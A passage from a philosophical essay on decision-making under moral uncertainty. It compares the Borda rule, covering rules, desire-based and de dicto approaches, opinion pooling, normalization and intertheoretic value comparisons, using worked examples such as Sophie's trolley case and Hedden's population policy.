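MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the Borda rule with Julia, a judge who is confident that a murder defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit. She has 35 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks the options in that order, 34 per cent in a common-sense theory that ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31 per cent in a deontological theory that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction. Under My Favourite Theory she should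 convict him, although she is certain that a retrial is at least second best. The Borda rule, which needs only a ranking from each theory and her credence in it, favours a retrial, with a score of 1.34 against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction.

In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill says he prefers the Borda rule to other voting rules mainly because it satisfies a condition he calls Updating Consistency: raising one's credence in a theory should never make the result worse according to that theory. Many respected voting rules violate this condition. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a military commander who has four plans and divides her credence among five moral views. One popular rule compares the plans in pairs and selects the one whose worst defeat is smallest, which is plan D. She then hears new arguments for a view that ranks D above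 B and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4, but the rule now selects B.

### Copies of an option

The Borda rule has a different weakness. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in T1, which ranks A over B, and 0.4 in T2, which ranks B over A. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so she should choose A. She then gains a third option, B′, a slightly worse copy of B that both theories rank just below B.

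| | Points on T1 (credence 0.6) | Points on T2 (credence 0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B′ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B now wins because both theories rank it above B′, which adds a full point to its score, while only T1 ranks A above B′, which adds 0.6 to A's. Yet nobody would choose B′, and its presence gives the agent no new reason for or against A or B.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by adding a measure, which assigns each option a share of the whole space of options. The shares add up to 1, and if an option is divided in two, its share is divided too. An option's score on a theory is the total share of the options the theory ranks below it minus the total share of those it ranks above it. They test this on the case of Sophie, who is watching a runaway train. She can do nothing and let it kill five people, flip a switch so that it kills one, or push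 a large man into its path. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 60 per cent in two forms of Kantianism, and the original Borda rule favours flipping the switch. If she can flip the switch either left or right, and counts these as two options, that rule favours doing nothing. With a measure, the two ways of flipping the switch split its one-third share, so each gets one sixth, and flipping it still wins.

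The repair works in Sophie's case because the two ways of flipping the switch are equally good. It works less well against B′, which is strictly worse than B. If A has half the measure, and B and B′ have a quarter each, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.15, so B still wins. B wins whenever B′ has more than a fifth of the total measure, however the rest is split between A and B. The threshold is 2p − 1, where p is the credence in T1, so when the agent's credence is almost evenly divided, B′ needs very little measure to change the verdict.

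It is hard to see who could set the measure for possible futures. Suppose humanity stays in the solar system in future A, settles the galaxy but leaves most of it wild in B, and leaves slightly less of it wild in B′. If the measure gives more space to plans that can be carried out in more ways, B′ might take up most of the space, because there are more ways to settle more stars. B would then win. If the measure instead gives half the space to staying and half to leaving, and B′ gets only a small part of the second half as a minor variant, A wins. Neither theory implies anything about the sizes of futures, so whoever sets the measure may settle the choice. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure could keep the rule from depending on morally irrelevant facts about the situation.

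In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (2018), the economist Klaus Nehring calls the Borda rule highly and implausibly sensitive to copies and to inferior options, and derives the weights of options from the voters' own rankings, so nobody has to choose them. Applied to moral theories, this would make the size of a future depend on which theories the agent finds credible, which is odd but less arbitrary than a size that someone chose.

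The winner can also depend on whether one scores only the options at hand or every conceivable option. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to score the options at hand, since nobody could work out where an option stands among all conceivable ones. But removing a losing option can then change the winner. In another of their cases, a manager choosing between three job applicants should hire C, who scores 1.1 against 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B. If A withdraws, the manager should hire B, because he has 60 per cent credence in views that rank B over C.

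### Whether ranks become strengths

Tarsney's more fundamental objection is that the Borda rule treats ordinal theories as cardinal, as if they implied how much better one option is than another. In Kant's ranking, for example, it counts the step from murder to lying as equal to the step from lying to failing to help. Adding an option ranked between murder and lying doubles the gap between those two.

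One defence of the Borda rule in ordinary elections supports the objection. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that this condition is too strict, because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how intensely people prefer one option to another. The number of options a human voter places between two candidates may well be evidence of intensity, but it can't be for a theory on which there are no intensities.

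MacAskill and colleagues deny that Borda scores represent choiceworthiness, and agree that claiming otherwise would be pretending that ordinal theories are cardinal. Yet their defence of the Borda rule seems to rely on equal spacing. They consider an agent with equal credence in two theories, one ranking A over B over C and the other reversing that order. The Borda rule gives a three-way tie. Some people would prefer B as the safe choice, and MacAskill and colleagues reply that an agent who is neutral about risk elsewhere should be neutral here. But risk neutrality produces a tie only if B lies, on average across the two theories, halfway between the best and worst options, and an ordinal theory has no halfway point.

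Tarsney proposes to replace the Borda rule with one that counts only pairwise victories. One option beats another if the agent has more credence in theories that rank it higher than in theories that rank it lower. Leaving ties aside, one option covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. The agent may choose any option that nothing covers. In the copied-option case, A beats both B and B′, so A covers them and remains the only permissible choice. The rule needs no measure. It also gives fairly good results in the commander's case. Plans A, B and D are permissible at first, and A, C and D are permissible after she raises her credence in the view that ranks C first and B third. The change is an improvement according to that view.

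This rule attributes less to ordinal theories, but it gives minority views less influence. When there are only two theories, the favourite option of the theory with more credence beats every alternative, so a theory with 49 per cent of the credence has no influence. The rule also gives less guidance when the pairwise victories form a cycle, as they do among the three job applicants, where it allows the manager to hire any of them.

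Neither rule suits theories that have meaningful distances between options. Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on another, and the agent has equal credence in both. B is nearly as good as the best option on each theory, yet all three options have the same Borda score. MacAskill and colleagues therefore keep the original numbers for theories like these, use Borda scores only for ordinal theories, and rescale both to the same variance before adding them.

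They reject merging in stages, which Tarsney favours, because it can violate Updating Consistency. Suppose that an agent has credence 4/9 in an ordinal theory that ranks A over B over C, and 2/9 in a cardinal theory with the same ranking. A second cardinal theory, with credence 3/9, is comparable with the first and reverses its ranking at equal stakes. Merging the two cardinal theories first produces a single ranking with C on top and a weight of 5/9, so C wins. If the agent then loses all credence in the first cardinal theory, A wins, even though that theory ranks A first.

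### When one theory leaves the expectation undefined

Incomparability causes a different problem, because expected choiceworthiness is a sum, and a sum with an undefined term is undefined. If an option is worth 10 on a theory with credence 0.999 and has no defined value on a theory with credence 0.001, its expected choiceworthiness is 0.999 × 10 plus an undefined quantity. The small credence does not help, because an undefined quantity multiplied by 0.001 is still undefined. MacAskill calls this problem infectious incomparability and finds it "pretty terrifying". It arises even if the agent only thinks an option might produce more of one value and less of another, as long as she has some credence in a theory that treats the two values as incomparable.

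The philosopher Jacob Ross had argued that one may simply ignore a theory that is silent about the options. If some theories rank A over B and none ranks B over A, one should choose A. MacAskill answers with the case of a leader of a world government who must choose among three policies:

- Under A, one billion people live at welfare level 4 and one billion at level 2, with moderate damage to the environment.
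- Under B, two billion people live at level 2, with no damage.
- Under C, five billion people live at level 2 and five billion at level 1, also with no damage.

One of the leader's theories compares only populations of the same size, and ranks A over B because average welfare is higher in A. Another theory values average welfare and the environment, treats them as incomparable, and ranks B over C. The last theory values total welfare and equality, treats these as incomparable too, and ranks C over A. No theory ranks any of these pairs the other way round, so by Ross's principle the leader should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

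MacAskill's own solution, in his thesis, is to work out which options would be rational if each theory were true, and only then combine the theories. Where a theory leaves two options incomparable, either is rational. Suppose an agent has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in nihilism, and can save a billion people. She then has 99 per cent credence that she should save them and 1 per cent credence that either choice is rational, so she should save them. MacAskill accepts that this procedure can recommend cyclical choices across a series of decisions.

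The procedure replaces the judgement that two options cannot be compared with the judgement that either will do, which never counts against the option a rival theory favours. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that a future of scientific discovery and one of close religious communities are incomparable, and her remaining credence is in a theory that slightly favours discovery. Under the procedure, she should choose discovery, because the incomparability theory is included in the calculation but cannot affect the result.

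The later solution from MacAskill and colleagues combines gap-filling with rescaling, and the combination recovers the obvious verdict that their agent should save a hundred lives rather than spare someone a headache. The way of filling the gaps that is least favourable to saving the lives assigns 1 to sparing the headache, barely more than 0 to saving the lives and 0 to doing nothing. After rescaling, utilitarianism assigns 1 to saving the lives, one millionth to sparing the headache and 0 to doing nothing. The two theories then have almost exactly the same variance, so the choice depends on the agent's credences, and she has 99.99 per cent credence in utilitarianism.

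This solution gives the incomparability theory too much influence when credence in it is high. Once that credence passes one half, the theory can prevent a verdict on its own. At 60 per cent, for example, one way of filling the gaps favours curing the headache and others favour saving the lives, so the agent gets no verdict. Under the earlier procedure, the theory has no influence and she would save the lives.

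Tarsney pointed out a further difficulty to MacAskill and colleagues. Classical hedonism seems to agree about the value of pleasure with a theory that values pleasure and beauty as incomparable goods, but the rescaling treats the two theories as having nothing in common. MacAskill and colleagues are not sure this is a mistake, but they suggest that one could, if necessary, rescale pleasure and beauty to the same variance within the second theory. That would preserve the agreement about pleasure, but only by setting an exchange rate between goods that are incomparable according to the theory.

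### Putting the agent's attitudes in place of the theory's values

Makins thinks that all these difficulties come from asking how much value a theory assigns to an option. Decision theory normally concerns an agent's own aims, so he asks how much she would desire the option on the supposition that the theory is true. The expected desirability of an option A is

ED(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × d(A | Tᵢ)

where C(Tᵢ) is again her credence in the theory and d(A | Tᵢ) is how much she desires A, supposing that Tᵢ is true.

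The theory no longer has to supply numbers. Makins imagines wondering whether to tell a friend the painful truth about their singing. One theory he considers favours whatever makes the friend happiest, and another absolutely prohibits dishonesty and assigns no values. He can still suppose that the prohibition is correct and consider how much he would then want to tell the truth, given everything else he cares about. All the numbers measure the strength of one person's desires, so they share a unit. An agent can even suppose that a theory with a circular ranking is true without her own preferences becoming circular.

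Richard Bradley, a philosopher of decision theory, has questioned whether one can compare desires across suppositions. On his view, a supposition is the standpoint from which one evaluates options, so a comparison needs a single supposition. Makins replies that people easily make the corresponding comparisons of belief. For example, they can judge whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive skin test. He also points out that wanting to go to the beach if it is sunny, but not if it is raining, involves such a comparison.

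Even if Makins is right about this, the numbers measure the agent's desires and reflect the theory only indirectly. Consider two citizens, each with credence 0.5 in a theory that demands sacrifices for distant generations and 0.5 in one that mildly favours spending the money now. On the supposition that the second theory is true, both desire spending to degree 4 and sacrifice to degree 0. On the supposition that the first is true, both desire spending to degree 0, but one desires sacrifice to degree 10 and the other, who is fonder of comfort, only to degree 2. Spending then has an expected desirability of 2 for both, while sacrifice has 5 for the first citizen and 1 for the second. The first should therefore choose sacrifice and the second spending, even though they have the same credences in the same theories.

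Makins accepts results of this kind. His subject is the best means to an agent's ends, and he holds that a person who cares too little about morality may be open to moral criticism without being irrational. He also argues that nobody is rationally required to desire things as strongly as a theory demands, which lets him prevent theories with enormous stakes from dominating decisions. This is a reasonable account of one person's choice, but if a group used it to include an excluded view, the view's influence would depend on how strongly other people desired what it demands. Someone who finds Sabbath observance tedious may be able to suppose that God commanded it and still want it very little.

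Carr also does without a separate value function for each theory, but uses beliefs about value instead of desires. Carr specifies value *de dicto*, as "the value of this option, whatever that is", so an agent can divide her credence directly among claims about how large that value is. She might be 70 per cent confident that doubling the population would make the future better by 10 units and 30 per cent confident that it would make it worse by 20. The expected change is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 unit, and she can calculate it without saying which theories her opinions are based on.

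This approach suits people whose moral beliefs do not form a theory. It also takes the agent's moral beliefs more seriously than Makins's approach does, because the agent's fondness for comfort has no bearing on what she thinks is valuable. But she needs beliefs about how much better or worse one thing is than another. If she has some credence that murder is worse than lying, but by no particular amount, that credence gives her no number to put into the formula.

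### Views that remain outside

MacAskill and colleagues' account still excludes people who reject expected value. They take a single expectation over moral theories and facts together, because Tarsney showed them that dealing with the facts first can violate Updating Consistency. They therefore average over the possible outcomes even for a theory like maximin, which looks only at the worst one. They defend this by classifying maximin as a view about rationality, and their method does not treat rationality as uncertain. Someone who thinks it morally wrong to gamble with humanity's survival would say that they have misclassified her moral view as a view about rationality.

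Other theories can be included only in a form that removes what is distinctive about them. If a theory ranks three futures in a circle, each has one future above it and one below, so all three have a Borda score of zero and the theory has no effect. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that one might treat absolute prohibitions as ordinal, which would stop them from overriding everything else. But the worst violation then counts for no more than last place in any other ranking, and enough credence in rival theories can outweigh it, so an absolutist would not recognise it as a prohibition.

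Tarsney suggests that a theory need only divide options into permissible and impermissible. My Favourite Option uses only this division, so it can include almost any theory, but it ignores everything else the theories contain. Tarsney also considers requiring that at least one option always be permissible, which would rule out moral dilemmas. The Borda rule cannot represent dilemmas either, because if every option is equally wrong, they all tie with a score of zero, just as they would if every option were fine.

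## Where the weights come from and why widely held views gain

Once a method includes a theory, the theory's influence depends largely on its credence. Every method takes the credences as given. MacAskill and colleagues argue that most people should be less sure of their moral views than they are, but do not otherwise discuss which credences people ought to have. They also leave open whether a method should use the credences a person actually has or the ones her evidence supports.

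A theory of individual choice can reasonably take credences as given, because a person who wonders what to do already has beliefs to start from. But a society has no credences until someone decides how to derive them from its members, and different methods favour different views.

### One person's doubt and a society's disagreement

A woman might be evenly torn between two views, or a population might be split, with half the people certain of one view and half certain of the other. If the population's credences are set by counting heads, each view gets a credence of one half in both cases, so every method gives the same verdict. But the argument for compromise in the case of Susan, the doctor with a human and a chimpanzee to treat, applies only to the uncertain woman. The population would need other reasons to compromise, such as fairness between citizens or the wish to avoid conflict.

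Some researchers who want AI systems to respect many people's values set this difference aside. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) treats the credence in a theory as the share of people who endorse it. Surveys such as the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, could supply the data.

The simplest alternative is to use the decision-maker's own credences. This gives the rest of society no say in the weights and builds the decision-maker's biases into them. MacAskill and colleagues list vested interests, peers, culture, religion and upbringing among the sources of moral bias, and add that some people may favour a theory just because they like to quantify things.

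One could instead use the credences that the evidence supports, whatever anyone believes. In principle this is the best answer, but people disagree about what the arguments support, and nobody has a track record that could settle the matter. A weather forecaster's past predictions show how reliable she is, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that one cannot directly check how often a person's moral beliefs have been correct, because fundamental moral truths are necessary truths. In practice, whoever assesses the evidence will rely on their own credences.

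A survey avoids letting one person set the weights, but somebody still has to choose the respondents. Philosophers have spent more time on the arguments than the general public, though they are a small, self-selected group who teach and hire one another. If a survey asks only for each person's favourite theory, someone who barely prefers utilitarianism counts as much as someone who is certain of it.

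### Pooling many people's credences

Pooling uses everybody's full set of credences. In linear pooling, the group's credence in a theory T is a weighted average of the members' credences:

P(T) = w₁P₁(T) + w₂P₂(T) + … + wₙPₙ(T)

Here Pᵢ(T) is person i's credence in T, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Geometric pooling multiplies the credences instead:

P(T) = c × P₁(T)^w₁ × P₂(T)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(T)^wₙ

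The constant c makes the group's credences add up to 1.

Each rule has a respectable argument for it. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that when there are more than two possibilities, linear pooling follows from two conditions: the group's credence in a claim should depend only on its members' credences in that claim, and the group should adopt any set of credences its members all share. They think these conditions can justify linear pooling as a fair procedure, but not as a way of finding the truth. An advantage of geometric pooling is that when everyone learns the same new fact, they can update their credences before or after pooling and get the same result.

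The two rules can produce very different weights. Suppose three people, whose opinions count equally, divide their credence among three views.

| | Religious view | Utilitarianism | Kantian ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cara | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear pool | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Geometric pool | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the three people are 80 per cent confident in the religious view, yet Cara's zero credence removes it from the geometric pool, because any product that includes zero is zero. Adding a million people like Ann would not change this. If Cara had 1 per cent credence in the religious view and split the rest evenly, the view's pooled credence would be about 35 per cent. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by restricting geometric pooling to people who rule nothing out. This is sensible for a panel of scientists, but it would exclude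 every citizen who is certain that some moral view is false.

The result of geometric pooling also depends on how the possibilities are divided, as *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, shows with an example about rain. In a moral version, two people each have credence 1/2 in Kantian ethics. One gives 1/6 to a first form of utilitarianism and 1/3 to a second, and the other does the reverse. If their credences are pooled over Kantian ethics and utilitarianism as a whole, each view gets 0.5. If they are pooled over all three theories, Kantian ethics gets about 0.51. Neither person has become more confident in it, but it gains because they disagree about which form of utilitarianism is right.

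Linear pooling has neither problem, but it gives confident people more influence. Suppose there are only two views, and 60 per cent of people have 0.55 credence in the first while everyone else is certain of the second. The first view is the majority's favourite, but its pooled credence is only 0.33. This would be fair if confident people were usually right. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who said they were 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and they suspect that overconfidence is at least as strong in ethics.

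Giving more weight to competent people can correct for this only in a limited way. Dietrich and List show that a linear pool generally yields coherent probabilities only if each person has the same weight on every question, so a coherent pool generally cannot give a theologian extra weight on religious ethics and an economist extra weight on theories of welfare.

### From popularity to influence

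These ways of deriving weights are likely to give a view more influence simply because many people hold it. MacAskill and colleagues hold that when equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people reject your moral view, you should become less confident in it. If one dissenter is evidence, many dissenters would seem to be more evidence, so your credence should move towards whatever most people believe. When a society relies on surveys or linear pools, a view's weight is just its average support. Because the methods give more influence to theories with more credence, they then favour views that are common when the survey takes place and give no influence to views that nobody has thought of.

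The claim about dissenters is right only if they formed their views somewhat independently. MacAskill and colleagues take dissent seriously because the other person may have intuitions, experiences or arguments that you lack, or may have avoided a mistake that you made. A second dissenter who copied the first adds little. Dietrich and List likewise distinguish between separate and shared evidence in groups. Suppose ten people each have 0.6 credence in the same one of two views. If each began with even odds and formed their opinion from separate evidence, the pooled credence should be about 0.98, because each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5. If all ten heard the same arguments and judged them alike, it should stay at 0.6.

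Moral opinions are clearly not independent in this way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, describes how people have often come to share values for reasons unrelated to whether those values are true. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Conquerors have often spread their religions too, and if Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian.

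Birth rates can have the same effect without any pressure. Suppose a community makes up 10 per cent of a population, and its couples have four children each while all other couples have two. If all the children keep their parents' views, the community will make up about 47 per cent of the population after three generations and 64 per cent after four. A survey would show a large gain in support, although nobody had heard a new argument or changed their mind.

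A view may also gain support because it is already popular. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,159 people judged everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Some participants then saw how other readers' verdicts had split, but not their arguments, and judged the dilemmas again. They changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent in a control group. Where their confidence could still rise, it did so in 25.9 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent in the control group. Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to evidence, and opinions about family quarrels may shift more easily than opinions about the purpose of civilization. But if people adjust their views after seeing a survey, the next survey partly measures the effect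 of the first, and treating it as fresh evidence would count the same opinions twice.

The obvious reply is that credence should follow arguments. Nothing in MEC or the other methods requires counting adherents, and a theory with a single adherent could deserve most of the credence. Tomasik (2013) takes a position of this kind in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. He thinks that other people's beliefs are evidence and that most new ideas are wrong, but that "most smart people disagree" should not end a debate, because somebody still has to show where the mistake is. This reply largely works for an individual, but the problem returns for a society, because its members disagree about which arguments are good, and combining their assessments means surveying or pooling them.

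A defender could also accept that popularity becomes weight and call this fair, because equal weights respect the people who hold the views, whether or not the views are true. This ideal is appealing, and it is more equal than the bargains Tomasik expects between rival factions, which he thinks will reflect each side's power. But it is a democratic principle about people and is not neutral between views. Someone who thinks that the interests of animals or future generations matter most can object that neither group can answer a survey. Forethought makes a related point about moral progress, noting that past victims of discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting and striking, which the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot do.

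### Views that nobody holds yet

Forethought suggests that the views people hold today may be a small and unrepresentative sample of those they would reach after much more thought. People who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so views that would later seem compelling may have no adherents now.

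Pooling opinions is difficult when only some members of a group have considered a view. Pettigrew (2022) examines four proposals for combining opinions when people assign probabilities to different sets of claims, argues that none of them works, and offers his own. If nobody has considered a view, pooling has no opinions about it to combine.

A cautious society could reserve 20 per cent of its credence for unknown theories. The reserve would not help MEC rank the options, because nobody knows how choiceworthy each option is on an unknown theory. It could still give the society a reason to keep learning. In an extension of Susan's case, MacAskill and colleagues suppose that she can pay $5 for a letter in which her future self explains what she concluded after long reflection. They think she ought to pay, although each of her theories implies that it would be better to keep the money and do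 the right thing at once. By similar reasoning, a society might delay irreversible choices. That would protect unknown views to some extent, but it would also disadvantage any known view on which delay is harmful.

### How finely to divide the theories

A view's influence can also depend on how many theories it counts as. In an example from Newberry and Ord, a person has 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10 per cent in egoism, the view that one should pursue one's own interest. Under My Favourite Theory she must follow egoism, because each variant of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent. She may therefore have to do something she is 90 per cent sure is wrong, even when she is 90 per cent sure that an alternative is permissible. My Favourite Option avoids this because it adds up the variants' credences.

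My Favourite Theory thus favours popular views only if their adherents agree on the details. A creed with one authoritative text has an advantage over a philosophical tradition that keeps producing refinements. Johan Gustafsson, who defends the rule, has suggested grouping theories that share a common unit and maximizing expected choiceworthiness within the group with the most credence. If the ten utilitarian variants share a unit, they form a group with 90 per cent of the credence, and egoism loses. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the original problem returns when the variants lack a common unit.

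MEC gives the same result however one splits a fixed credence among versions of a theory, but the way theories are divided can affect the credences themselves. Someone who has no idea which theory is right might spread her credence evenly over a list of theories. If the list contains utilitarianism and egoism, each gets 50 per cent. If it contains ten forms of utilitarianism and one of egoism, utilitarianism gets 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and becomes dominant, although the same subdivision makes it lose under My Favourite Theory.

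### Two options and a weighted majority vote

Normalization is meant to give theories an equal say for equal credence, but in a choice between two options it gives the larger side complete control. Suppose the options are A and B. Normalizing by range sets each theory's better option to 1 and its worse option to 0. Every theory that prefers A then adds its full credence to A's score, and every theory that prefers B does the same for B, so

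EC(A) − EC(B) = (total credence in theories that prefer A) − (total credence in theories that prefer B)

Normalizing by variance has the same result. With only two options, a theory's standard deviation is proportional to the difference in value it assigns them, so dividing by it makes that difference equal for every theory. Theories that value both options equally don't affect the choice. In either case, MEC becomes a majority vote weighted by credence, and the size of the original difference no longer matters.

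Suppose a society must decide whether to begin settling other stars. On a view with 51 per cent credence, settlement is slightly better than staying, and the choice matters less than almost any other. On a view with 49 per cent credence, settlement would be the worst thing humanity could do. If we normalize each view over these two options alone, settlement wins by 0.51 to 0.49.

MacAskill and colleagues use a case with the same proportions against My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option. An agent can seriously harm many people to prevent slightly greater harm to others. She has 51 per cent credence that doing so would be marginally better and 49 per cent that it would be gravely wrong, and they call it reckless to go ahead. They assume the two theories' stakes are comparable, so MEC needs no normalization and can take the gravity of the wrong into account. If the stakes are not comparable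 and one normalizes within the decision, MEC also favours the reckless act.

The unfairness grows with repetition. If the two views disagree about a hundred choices of this kind, and the society normalizes each choice separately, the view with 51 per cent of the credence wins every time. If the credences are the shares of people who hold each view, the method amounts to a series of referendums in which the same minority always loses. The society could avoid this by normalizing over many decisions at once, by having representatives of the views bargain over the whole series, or by holding lotteries.

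Adding a third option can also change the result. If the society could settle a few distant systems and leave the rest alone, and this compromise scored 0.9 on both normalized scales, it would win with an overall score of 0.9. A widely held view therefore does best when the future is presented as a choice between two options.

### Credences that vary from option to option

Szabo and Modgil suggest that credences should not depend on popularity alone. They adjust each theory's credence to the circumstances, separately for each option, because surveys use simplified cases. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital can save only one of two rooms. One holds insulin that many patients will need if a military blockade continues, and the other holds an unconscious patient. The robot lacks the computing power to predict reliably whether the blockade will last, so an evaluation that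 depends on long calculations gets less weight.

Act utilitarianism has an initial credence of 0.6 and evaluates both rooms by calculating consequences. Two-level utilitarianism has an initial credence of 0.4 and uses rules where they exist and calculation otherwise. It has a rule about saving lives that covers the right room, but none that covers the left. Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever it relies on calculation, then rescale the credences for each room so that they add up to 1.

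| | Credence for left room | Value of left room | Credence for right room | Value of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, but MEC now favours the right one. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a method to rank one option above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods, including MEC, can violate this principle. They regard the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. In a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.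 Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not a defect and that the usual criteria for judging such methods need rethinking.

The analogy is weaker than it looks because an admission rate has a real zero, which an interval scale lacks. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values does not change what the theory implies about the rooms, but the left room then wins, scoring 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 to the right room's 0. With a single set of credences, the subtraction would lower both totals equally. When the credences differ between options, the verdict depends on where each theory's zero lies, and for most theories there is no fact about that.

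Poor forecasts are also a doubtful reason to reduce credence in a theory at all. A utilitarian can handle the robot's uncertainty about the blockade by weighting the possible outcomes by their probability, without becoming less confident in utilitarianism. This distinction matters a great deal for decisions about the long-run future, where consequences are hardest to predict. If a society adjusted credences as Szabo and Modgil propose, views that judge options by their distant effects would lose most of their weight in the decisions that are most important by their own standards, and rule-based views would gain that weight.

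## Comparing what is at stake between theories

Credences are only half of what MEC needs. The theories must also share a unit, and an interval scale leaves each theory's unit arbitrary.

Multiplying all of a theory's values by the same positive number doesn't change how the theory ranks options, but it can change which option MEC ranks highest. Suppose a society has 90 per cent credence in a stewardship view, which favours leaving other stars alone, and 10 per cent in a growth view, which favours settling them.

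| | Stewardship view (credence 0.9) | Growth view (credence 0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness | Growth view × 1,000 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Settle | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

A supporter of the growth view would see no difference between its two columns, but MEC favours staying if we use one column and settling if we use the other. MEC favours settling whenever the multiplier is above 90, and neither view implies that the right multiplier is above or below 90.

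The same difficulty arises between closely related theories. Total utilitarianism ranks futures by the sum of everybody's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by wellbeing per person. In *Does MITE Make Right?* (MITE, "maximize intertheoretic expectation", is another name for MEC), Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the present average is x, total happiness rises from 6 billion x to 12 billion x, while the average falls by x/2. Taken at face value, the gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view. MEC therefore favours the policy unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in average utilitarianism, a result Hedden thinks is crazy.

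One could multiply the average view's values by the size of the population, so that making one person slightly happier counts equally on both views. But the policy increases the population from 6 billion to 24 billion, and the result depends on which figure is used. Multiplying by 6 billion makes the loss on the average view 3 billion x, and the agent should adopt the policy if their credence in the total view is above one third. Multiplying by 24 billion makes the loss 12 billion x, and that credence must be above two thirds. An agent who is evenly divided should therefore adopt the policy on the first calculation and reject it on the second. Hedden argues that every choice of numbers has this defect. For a given fall in average happiness, the verdict switches from the average view's to the total view's once the population grows enough, and nothing in either theory determines how much growth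 is enough.

### The sceptics' argument

Hedden concludes that such comparisons have no principled basis. MacAskill and colleagues count Edward Gracely, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman among those who hold that theories are never comparable, and report that John Broome thinks they almost never are. The most general argument for scepticism, which they credit to Ittay Nissan-Rozen, runs as follows:

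1. A theory's ranking of options and gambles determines its choiceworthiness function only up to an arbitrary unit and zero point.
2. Nothing else in the theory could determine the unit.
3. So there is no fact about whether one unit on one theory is larger or smaller than one unit on another.
4. When theories disagree about which option is better, the verdict of MEC depends on such facts.
5. So MEC gives no verdict when theories disagree.

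One reply is that some comparisons are obvious, so the argument must contain a mistake. If animals have the same rights as humans, killing one is much worse than if they have none. People also understand the remark that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong while Jane considers it an abomination. A sceptic could say this means only that extramarital sex ranks low on Jane's list of acts and nearer the middle on James's. MacAskill and colleagues answer that ranks cannot explain why someone with a modest credence in animal rights has good reason to avoid factory-farmed chicken, even if she thinks eating it is probably slightly better. That judgement makes sense only if more is at stake on one view than on the other.

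They also point out that hard cases such as average and total utilitarianism show only that some pairs of theories cannot be compared, which does not rule out comparing others. Where comparison fails, they would rescale the theories statistically.

These replies defeat the claim that theories are never comparable. Broome's weaker claim is harder to answer, because in the easiest cases the two views differ on only one question, while the views in disputes about the long-run future often have much less in common. To show that those views are comparable too, a defender of MEC has to explain what makes a comparison true, and the explanation has to apply beyond the easy cases.

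### Cases and values on which theories agree

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested finding a difference that is equally large on both theories and using it as the common unit. Sepielli's version uses three options that both theories rank A over B over C. The theories must also agree on how the gap between A and B compares with the gap between B and C. Sepielli then assumes that each gap is the same size on both theories.

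Hedden shows that Sepielli's proposal leads to contradictions. Average and total utilitarianism agree that, in a world with one inhabitant, raising that person's happiness from 4 to 10 is three times as great an improvement as raising it from 2 to 4. They also agree on this ratio in worlds with two equally happy inhabitants. If we match the theories on the one-person worlds, the gaps between the two-person worlds are twice as large on the total view. If we match them on the two-person worlds, the one-person gaps no longer match. Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

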